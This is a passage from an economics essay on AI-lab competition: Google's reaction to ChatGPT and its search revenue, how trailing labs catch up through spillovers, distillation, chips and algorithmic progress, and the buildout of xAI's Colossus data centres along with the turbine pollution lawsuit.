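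Companies may also overestimate what they stand to lose. In *Competition and Innovation: Did Arrow Hit the Bull's Eye?*, Shapiro (2012) argues that firms innovate to gain or protect profitable sales, and that they have less reason to do so when customers rarely switch. If most people stay with Google out of habit, a rival's better chatbot does Google limited harm. Google's search revenue was still growing by 17% a year in mid-2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), but that could be because the danger was exaggerated or because the spending averted it.

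A company may be able to avoid the penalty more cheaply by buying the patent from the winner. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on firms being unable to sell their patents. In the example above, a newcomer that wins the patent can earn $6 billion a year by competing, while the established firm would pay up to $9 billion a year to own the new product alone. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off. The established firm then doesn't need to outspend a newcomer that is better at research, and in Salant's analysis the more efficient newcomer always wins the race.

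AI labs usually sell access to many customers at once, so a company that buys access can't keep the technology from its competitors, but it can still offer a comparable product. Apple has chosen to do this by licensing a model. As long as a good model is for sale, the penalty for failing to build one is roughly the price of access plus the risk that the supplier will raise that price or withdraw the model. Google and Meta may consider that risk too large, but they would have to show that it justifies the difference in cost between building a model and buying access.

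The leader's response could also cancel the effect of a penalty. The leader works at a fixed pace in the two-stage race, but in Fudenberg and colleagues' sprinting model it can speed up to stop the follower from catching up. If the follower in the earlier example of that model would also lose 40 if beaten, it has more reason to sprint, so the leader sprints 79% of the time instead of 70%. The follower still sprints only one time in five and does no better on average than if it quit. A follower two steps behind still gives up at once.

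Leaders can also have existing profits to protect. If the leader in this race would also lose 40 by being beaten, the follower sprints only one time in seven. *The Effect of Entry on R&D Investment of Leaders* (Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the threat of new entrants leads the average firm to invest less and the established leader to invest more. A penalty for losing does most to keep a follower racing when the leader is already going as fast as it can.

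## Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management declared a "code red" before the end of December. Grant and Metz reported this in The New York Times, drawing on an internal memo and an audio recording. Pichai held a series of meetings on AI strategy. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to new AI products, which it hoped to show at a conference in May. One executive called the effort make or break for the company. Advertising, which a chatbot threatened, had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before.

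Google's response looks like a reaction to a losing penalty. But ChatGPT also showed every technology company that the prize was larger than it had thought, which could explain Google's extra effort even if its search business had not been under threat.

The timing of Google's response is better evidence for the penalty. Grant and Metz reported that Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, but had been slow to release it to the public. They wrote that Google was cautious because chatbots were a poor place for advertisements and because false or offensive answers could damage its brand. The replacement effect gives a company reason to hold a product back only until a rival offers one, and Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

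Pichai gave a simpler explanation in 2025. He said that Google's chatbot had still been too faulty to release, and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Both explanations may be true, and I don't see how an outsider could tell which mattered more.

### Bard's expensive mistake

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional example included Bard's incorrect answer that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken them years earlier. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% on 8 February, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

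A wrong answer about a telescope costs almost nothing in sales, so investors must have been worried about something else, most likely Google's ability to keep up. Alphabet's market value fell by about half as much as it would, on the earlier estimate, if a quarter of its search profit disappeared for good. But the fall is a very noisy measure of the penalty for falling behind, because Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology only the day before, and investors may have been reacting partly to that.

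### One model programme instead of several

Google had two large AI research groups at the time. Google Brain was part of Google's research division, and DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 and left largely independent. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, described the groups' overlapping work on the podcast Latent Space. Brain had a language-model project, other teams in Brain and Google Research were working on multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), and DeepMind had its own Chinchilla and Flamingo models. Dean wrote a one-page memo arguing that it was "stupid" to divide the company's computing power and its best people this way. He proposed a single multimodal model, which became Gemini.

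The podcast's host offered a related explanation for Google's lag. Someone who had worked at both Google and OpenAI had told him that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, while Google gave every researcher a quota of computing time. Dean said he somewhat agreed. Such quotas work well enough for many small experiments but are poorly suited to training one very large model.

Google merged the two groups on 20 April 2023. *Google DeepMind*, the staff announcement by Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put Hassabis in charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and his first task was to help lead work on a series of multimodal models. Pichai promised the new group "the computational resources of Google". In his own note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) asked for more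 speed and simpler decision-making.

The merger changed less immediately than these announcements suggest. Brain and DeepMind had reportedly begun working together on Gemini by March, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. The rest of Google Research stayed separate, under another executive. A year later, Pichai was still moving model-building teams into Google DeepMind and combining computing infrastructure teams, partly to allocate computing power better, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

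Still, Dean was satisfied with the result. In July 2024 he said that Google could now "pool the compute" for one large effort (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*). But some employees were demoralised by the rush to release products and said that Google was compromising on misinformation to catch up, according to Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*.

The race models don't account for a reorganisation like this. They assume that a firm gets as much progress as it pays for, so a follower can catch up only by spending more or by learning from others. Google was already paying for several large research efforts and could improve its chances by combining them. Because this required little extra spending, it gave Google a reason to stay in the race with or without a penalty. The first part of Google's escalation was therefore mostly a matter of reassigning people and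 chips, and the record capital expenditure came later.

### Catching up, then falling behind again

Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's GPT-4 still ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. Google later apologised for historically inaccurate images that Gemini produced, and the AI-written answers in Google Search at one point recommended eating glue.

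Google's models then improved a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Epoch index in March 2025, two years and four months after ChatGPT's release, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in November. Google put Gemini 3 into Search and many of its other products the day it was released.

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" of his own. He told staff that OpenAI would concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising, according to Goldman. OpenAI was still well ahead, with a reported 800 million weekly users to Gemini's 650 million monthly users. Monthly counts are higher because they include people who use a product less than once a week. Race models predict a reaction like Altman's between close rivals.

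Google later lost its lead. It had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 but dropped it and moved on to Gemini 4, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. 24 Kanal's *Gemini 4 Argon* says the cancellation let rivals pull ahead. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only for governments and trusted partners, and opened it to paying subscribers some weeks later. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At Google's introductory prices, Argon costs 60% as much per task.

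Argon's results in programming, where Google had fallen furthest behind, are mixed. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, against 74.1% for Astra, by Google's figures. It came behind three rivals on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, according to El Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Pichai said that Argon and Carbon were leading at the frontier, but some employees feared that Google had not fully caught up, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet loses over $500 billion in market value*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

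### Whether search was in danger

Google's search revenue has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Comparing the same quarter of each year removes the effect of the Christmas shopping season:

| Third quarter of | Search revenue | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $40 billion | |
| 2023 | $44.0 billion | 11% |
| 2024 | $49.4 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% |

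The 2023 figures come from Anue鉅亨's *Alphabet單日市值蒸發1666億美元 美股史上第五慘*, which also gives the growth rate I used to calculate 2022. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and the latest come from its *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026).

The 2023 figure suggests that Google's managers overestimated the danger, at least in the short run. Bard was Google's only competitor to ChatGPT that autumn, and search still grew by 11%. One explanation is that a chatbot can answer many of the questions people would otherwise ask Google without taking much of its advertising money. OpenAI was still postponing its advertising plans three years after ChatGPT's release, so advertisers could not follow their customers there. Even now, visits from ChatGPT advertisements are worth less to shops. A study of almost 1,900 websites put the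 revenue per visit in the United States at $0.89, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search advertisement, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* (2026). TechCentral.ie points out that ChatGPT's users may be less ready to buy.

Google's response may have averted a later loss. Search revenue growth rose to 17% in the last quarter of 2025 and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, after Google added AI-written answers and then AI Mode, a part of Search that works like a chatbot. Google says these features lead people to search more. That could explain the faster growth, but so could a strong advertising market, and we can't know how Search would have done without Gemini.

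Then growth fell to 17% in the second quarter of 2026 and 12% in the third. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed mainly exchange rates, but also lower spending by some Asian retailers and the end of the football World Cup. He also acknowledged that AI Mode was growing quickly and that its searches earned less than ordinary ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) argues that AI Mode is the only one of these causes likely to grow, and estimates that exchange rates account for one or two of the five lost percentage points. Its author discloses running a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers.

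I think the click figures further weaken the exchange-rate explanation. Growth in paid clicks slowed from 13% to 8%, about as much as revenue growth did. A stronger dollar reduces what Google earns from each foreign click, but it doesn't reduce the number of clicks. Revenue per click grew by nearly 4% in both quarters, so almost all of the slowdown in revenue growth came from slower growth in clicks. AI answers could well be one cause, although retailers cutting their advertising would have the same effect.

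The amounts are small so far. Five percentage points of growth equal about $2.8 billion a quarter. If AI Mode accounted for half of that, it would cost Google about 2% of its search revenue.

Google owns AI Mode, so any search revenue it loses to AI Mode comes from the replacement effect, not from losing to a rival. Amr Awadallah, who ran a start-up working on similar technology, predicted this in the original "code red" report, saying that people who got a perfect answer from Google would not click on any advertisements. On its own, the replacement effect should have made Google introduce AI Mode slowly. Moving quickly makes sense only if Google expects that people would otherwise take those questions to ChatGPT or Claude, or that AI answers will soon earn as much as ordinary searches. Schindler said that most searches in AI Mode were additional ones, which would mean they replace few ordinary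 searches, but Google has not published the data.

Google's public statements are not much help in judging the danger, because each argument suited its audience. For much of 2026, Google told investors and advertisers that AI would make search bigger. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* recalls that Google's lawyers, defending it in antitrust cases, had pointed to the rapid progress of AI as proof of fierce competition.

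Investors took the slowdown badly. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% on 29 October 2026, their worst day since the company listed in 2004, according to Gulf News' *Google-parent Alphabet ends down more than 12% on disappointing results*. The fall removed about $500 billion of market value, five times as much as was lost after Bard's mistake. But Alphabet also reported that it had spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter, so investors were partly reacting to the cost of the response. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026) still called 12% growth a good number.

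### How far behind Google really was

In late 2022 Google had most of what it needed to build a popular chatbot, including LaMDA and DeepMind, one of the most successful AI laboratories in the world. If Pichai is right that Google would have launched a chatbot within months, it was perhaps one step behind in the race models' terms, and most of those models predict that a follower that close will keep trying. However, Google may not have been a near-equal, since it took more than two years to reach the first place it held in March 2025, and many of the scientists behind its best-known work had left by the time of the merger.

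Google had other advantages that most followers lack. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it doesn't have to buy all its computing power from the same suppliers as its rivals. It could put a new model in front of billions of people through Search and its other products, without having to persuade them to try a new app. Search revenue also paid for its failed early attempts. Google still fell behind again in 2026, so these advantages evidently make a recovery easier but don't guarantee that it lasts.

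Google can also profit when a rival does well. Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic, which is among the biggest customers of Google's cloud business. That business made a profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Claude draws people away from Google Search, Alphabet recovers part of the lost revenue through its cloud sales and its stake, which reduces the penalty for losing to Anthropic. Selling cloud services to Anthropic also gives Google a reason to build data centres, however good Gemini is.

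Google's behaviour is consistent with a penalty for losing, but it is a weak test of the prediction that falling behind discourages labs from spending. Google already had the researchers, chips and users that a start-up equally far behind would have had to acquire, so its recovery is little evidence of whether catching up would have been worth the cost for a start-up.

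## How a late lab can shorten the gap

A start-up acquiring researchers and chips may not have to pay as much as the leader did, because some of the leader's knowledge spills over to rivals. In the race model of Liu and colleagues, these spillovers can bring a firm that has stopped investing close enough to the leader that it starts investing again.

AI labs use most of their research computing to find out what works, which produces a lot of knowledge that could spill over to other labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. A follower that knew the results in advance could skip many of these experiments.

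### Published research and open models

Some of the results are public. Google, for example, published a paper on the transformer, the design that all current frontier models use. A follower gets more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because it can download the model, study its design and continue training it instead of starting from scratch.

Just knowing that something is possible can help a late lab catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other labs had reasoning models within months, including the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which released R1. By a speculative estimate, R1 took a tenth as much computation as o1. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven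 months of its release.

A follower that knows the method still has to make it work. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't skip most experiments. Leaders also read the same papers and download the same open models, so a published method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

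The leading labs also publish less about their newer methods. In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which showed how to divide computing between a larger model and more data. The equivalent results for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, remain largely unpublished, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The supply of open models depends on company policy, which can change quickly. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1 openly, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models.

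### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can also train its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger model, which AI researchers loosely call distillation. This passes on the stronger model's abilities without revealing how its developer achieved them.

How much a new model learns from R1's answers depends on the model's size and the task. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each step of an answer. It scores 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scores 94.3% on MATH and 62.1% on GPQA. One with 1.5 billion parameters scores 83.9% on MATH, but its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

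Distillation takes little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Epoch AI concludes, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

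The leader can block distillation by keeping its best model to itself or limiting it to selected customers, as Google did at first with Gemini 4 Argon. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own mistakes. Distilled models may also do worse in everyday use than on the tests their developers had in mind. A lab that only copies its rival's answers has no obvious way to overtake that rival.

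### People and chips

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including what failed. Epoch AI estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so more people each year know how a leading lab works. New employees can pass on what they know within weeks, although some of it will soon be out of date.

Low pay is usually what keeps a late lab from hiring researchers away from the leaders. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the leaders still pay about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. A poorer lab may therefore lose more people to the leaders than it gains from them. A rich company that trails can sometimes outbid the leaders, and Meta's hiring offers in 2025 are the best-known example.

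Chips are easier to obtain, because a follower can buy or rent the same ones as the leader. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so around 70% of it is less than a year old. A company that starts buying late has therefore missed less of the total stock than one might expect. xAI's Colossus data centres show how quickly a newcomer with enough money can acquire chips.

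American export controls restrict Chinese labs' access to advanced chips, although some labs get around this by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold difference.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

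Better methods and data also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers agree that the amount needed falls quickly, but their estimates of the rate differ greatly.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results, published from 2012 to 2023, on how well models predict text. Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing required for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that it falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

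The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the training computation needed to reach a given capability level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. At each of a series of levels, it tracks the models that reached the level with less computation than any before them. The median fall across levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives a factor of nearly 60.

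Suppose a leader pays $100 million for the computing in a final training run. A follower that wants the same capability a year later would pay:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | $33 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central figure | 6 times | $17 million |
| The same, full range | 1 to 50 times | $100 million to $2 million |
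| MIRI, median | 16 times | $6.3 million |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | $1.7 million |

These figures assume that the price of computing stays the same, and they leave out spending on experiments. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio applied here, the leader would have spent another $900 million on experiments. A follower that could skip half of them would save $450 million, several times the highest estimate of its savings on the final run.

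### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI also counted improvements from later training stages, which have mattered much more since reasoning models appeared.

MIRI also measured catch-up, meaning how cheaply anyone can match a capability that already exists. Frontier progress, meaning the improvement that better methods would bring to the leader's next model, may well be slower because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Catch-up is the right measure for a follower, but it already includes savings from distillation and copied methods, so adding those savings to MIRI's figure would count them twice.

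The data are also thin. MIRI's estimates for individual capability levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and some rest on only two or three models. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, partly because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Even so, the critic's forecast for the following year implied about a 13-fold fall. The author expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

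Some methods also save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced when the training run was very small, and 26 times as efficient when the run was 30 times larger. A follower with few chips therefore gains less from the same published method than a leader with many.

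In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now suggests a pace of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, the follower's bill would be $10 million. Ho also acknowledges that one of his papers assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which could have overstated the pace by a factor of up to nine.

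### How long a lead lasts

Leads at the top have become short. GPT-4 ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The 17 models that led from then until June 2026 ranked first for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days.

The lead passed to a different company less often than every seven weeks, because in at least four cases OpenAI replaced its own model, for example when GPT-5 Pro succeeded GPT-5 in October 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored half a point higher, but the uncertainty interval around each score is about nine points wide. xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Muse Spark never reached first place. The turnover shows close competition among a few leaders, which nearly all race models would predict, but it is weaker evidence about labs that are well behind.

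Open-weight models are better evidence of how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leaders. Their average lag was four months in early 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI measured in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags in some fields, with six to seven months in cyber capabilities (measured in October 2026) and about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

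The four-month figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. That would make it nearly eight months. But testers often run open models through outside companies, which may not run them at full quality, so the private results could exaggerate the gap.

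### Catching up with a moving target

A follower that spends $6 million to match last year's best model is still a year behind. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this usual measure, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A lab could be four months behind on the usual measure and need a year to reach the leader's present level, or never reach it.

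Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the leader's effective computing grows twelvefold a year. A follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the chips would then trail by 11 months, the time the leader's effective computing takes to grow tenfold. If distillation reduced the follower's disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag would fall to about five months. Under the estimate that methods become six times as efficient each year, the lags would be about nine and four months.

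This is only an illustration, since there is little public data on training runs after 2024, but it produces lags of roughly the size Epoch AI has measured. In it, a lag lasts as long as the difference in computing power does, so the follower has to increase its computing power faster than the leader to catch up.

Cheap copying can therefore give a trailing lab a reason to spend less. By MIRI's median estimate, a lab willing to stay a year behind could match each of the leader's models with a sixteenth of the computing. Spillovers more easily explain why a trailing lab might stay in the race than why it would spend more. They encourage it to spend more mainly when it can close most of the gap by copying and the rest by buying chips. That case is close to the model of Aghion, Harris and colleagues, in which a single success lets the follower catch up with the leader, and followers work harder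 than leaders.

### When the leader's models do the research

A lead could become harder to close if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would have the best AI for that research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported several signs of such an effect. A typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its models could make a small training program run three times as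 fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But people still chose most of the problems, and none of these figures measures how much sooner the next Claude will arrive.

Evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

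Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much research effort improves efficiency, how much a more capable model increases research effort, and how much efficiency improves capability. In their rough calibration, 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency, and each additional point on the Epoch index makes research about 9% more productive. The third quantity is 6.5, so

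1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A result above 1 would mean self-sustaining acceleration, which would require a productivity gain of about 15% per point. At 0.6, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, then just under 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The feedback would more than double the effect of any advantage the leader has, but would not make that effect keep growing by itself.

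This result depends heavily on the disputed efficiency estimates. The calibration assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold each year, as Ho suggests, and nothing else changes, the result is about 1.2, above the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

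A trailing lab's prospects depend heavily on whether it can use the leader's models. If each point of lead raises research productivity by 9%, an 8-point lead would make the leader's research about twice as productive as that of a follower limited to its own models. If the leader sells its best model, the follower's engineers can use it too, and the leader's only remaining advantages are having had it earlier and being able to run more copies.

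The need for computing power could also limit the leader's advantage. If research progress depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run, better AI researchers will add little without more computing power, and a trailing lab with large data centres could keep up. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments was inconclusive.

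## xAI's Colossus data centres

If a shortage of computing power is the main thing holding trailing labs back, a newcomer with enough money should be able to catch up with the leading labs by buying more of it. xAI is the closest there is to a test of this. Elon Musk founded the company in July 2023 with eleven researchers and no older business to protect. Fourteen months later it was running what was probably the largest AI data centre in the world.

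xAI had already closed part of the gap by then. It trained Grok-2 on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in August 2024 the model ranked among the most capable on some leaderboards, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. The new data centre, called Colossus, can't take the credit for that.

### How xAI built the first cluster

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in Memphis, Tennessee, 122 days after starting work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a data centre of this kind normally takes about four years, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*.

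xAI saved time at the outset by leasing an empty Electrolux appliance factory, so it had walls and a roof from the first day. What the factory lacked was electricity. In July 2024 the site had 8 megawatts (MW), and the local substation could supply 50 MW at most, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the cluster. The city's utility expected Colossus to need up to 150 MW. At that rate, 8 MW would have run about 5,000 of the chips, and the whole substation about 33,000.

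xAI asked for another 100 MW from the grid but did not wait for it. It brought in portable generators that burn natural gas and ran them from a gas main. It also installed large Tesla batteries to smooth the load, because chips in a training run all calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, which makes their power use jump up and down. The generators probably saved more time than anything else xAI did, and they also led to a long dispute over air pollution.

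xAI split the chips among four halls of 25,000 and bought the racks from two suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, roughly half from each. This meant that crews could fit out one hall while others were still unfinished. Every rack held 64 chips and had its own cooling pump, so the work consisted largely of repeating one installation about 1,560 times. Nvidia says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, which leaves about 100 days for the building, power and cooling. The division into halls may have had a drawback, since Lockwood mentions rumours that xAI did not design the four halls to run as a single system.

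Chips were scarce, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were trying to buy the same ones. Musk was already an important customer of Nvidia through Tesla, which planned to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia's hardware that year. xAI also took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, an option few AI start-ups have. This shortened xAI's wait, but Tesla lost the use of the chips.

### What outsiders could confirm

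The 122-day and 19-day figures both come from the companies that built Colossus, which stood to gain from impressing customers and investors. Some accounts also give 19 days as the time taken to install all 100,000 chips, a stronger claim than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 chips were running on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September, which would fit xAI starting up a single hall first. But 2 September is also the date of Musk's announcement, so the estimate may partly rely on it.

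The general claim that xAI built Colossus very quickly holds up well. Colossus was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of for more than nine months, until Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, overtook it in June 2025. Musk had promised to double Colossus to 200,000 chips within "a few months", and Epoch AI dates that size to February 2025.

### Colossus 2

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers there by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment. They write that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much. Epoch AI's estimates show that the site still had no computing power in early September. By 19 October, a little over seven months after the purchase, it was a larger data centre than the first Colossus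 had been at its opening.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which count a newer and faster chip as more than one H100:

| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | |
| November 2025 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| April 2026 | 280,000 | 560,000 |
| August 2026 | 280,000 | 1,112,000 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI put the power capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, the most of any AI data centre. New Carlisle had passed it by November with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so it is uncertain which site has more capacity. The figures are for the power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses.

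Musk's forecasts are much higher than the measurements. He has said Colossus 2 will hold around 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. If a Blackwell chip counts as two and a half H100s, that would be 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects 1.8 million for early 2027.

xAI also seems to build cheaply. A draft of SpaceX's stock-market prospectus said that the first two clusters at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million a megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the number from later versions. It must leave out the chips, because Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for the whole site works out at nearly $38 million a megawatt. On those figures, xAI's savings on buildings and power would come to about $8 million a megawatt, or roughly a fifth of the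 total.

### The dispute over the gas turbines

Air pollution around Memphis had exceeded national limits for three years in a row before Colossus opened. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said xAI was running as many as 35 gas turbines at the first site without permits. xAI later removed 20 of them and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

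For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator accepted that trailer-mounted turbines were temporary and mobile, and let them run for up to twelve months without air permits. xAI rented many of them from Solaris. Buying new ones could have taken far longer, since the wait for some large gas turbines is now more than five years.

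The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026 over its Colossus 2 turbines. The plant then had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, according to the complaint, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. xAI had increased the number to 69 by October, according to Infobae's *Avanza la demanda contra xAI de Elon Musk por contaminar* (2026). The plaintiffs estimate that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma, but no court has ruled on that estimate.

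The US Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing partly that the data centre mattered to national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit and found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The case can go ahead, but the court has not decided whether xAI broke the law or whether it must switch off turbines while the case proceeds.

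xAI said in August that it would replace the turbines that lack permits with a larger plant that has them, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Until then the company is exposed. The original 27 turbines alone could supply about half of Colossus 2's present capacity, so an order to stop using them could undo much of the time xAI saved.

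### Idle chips and rented chips

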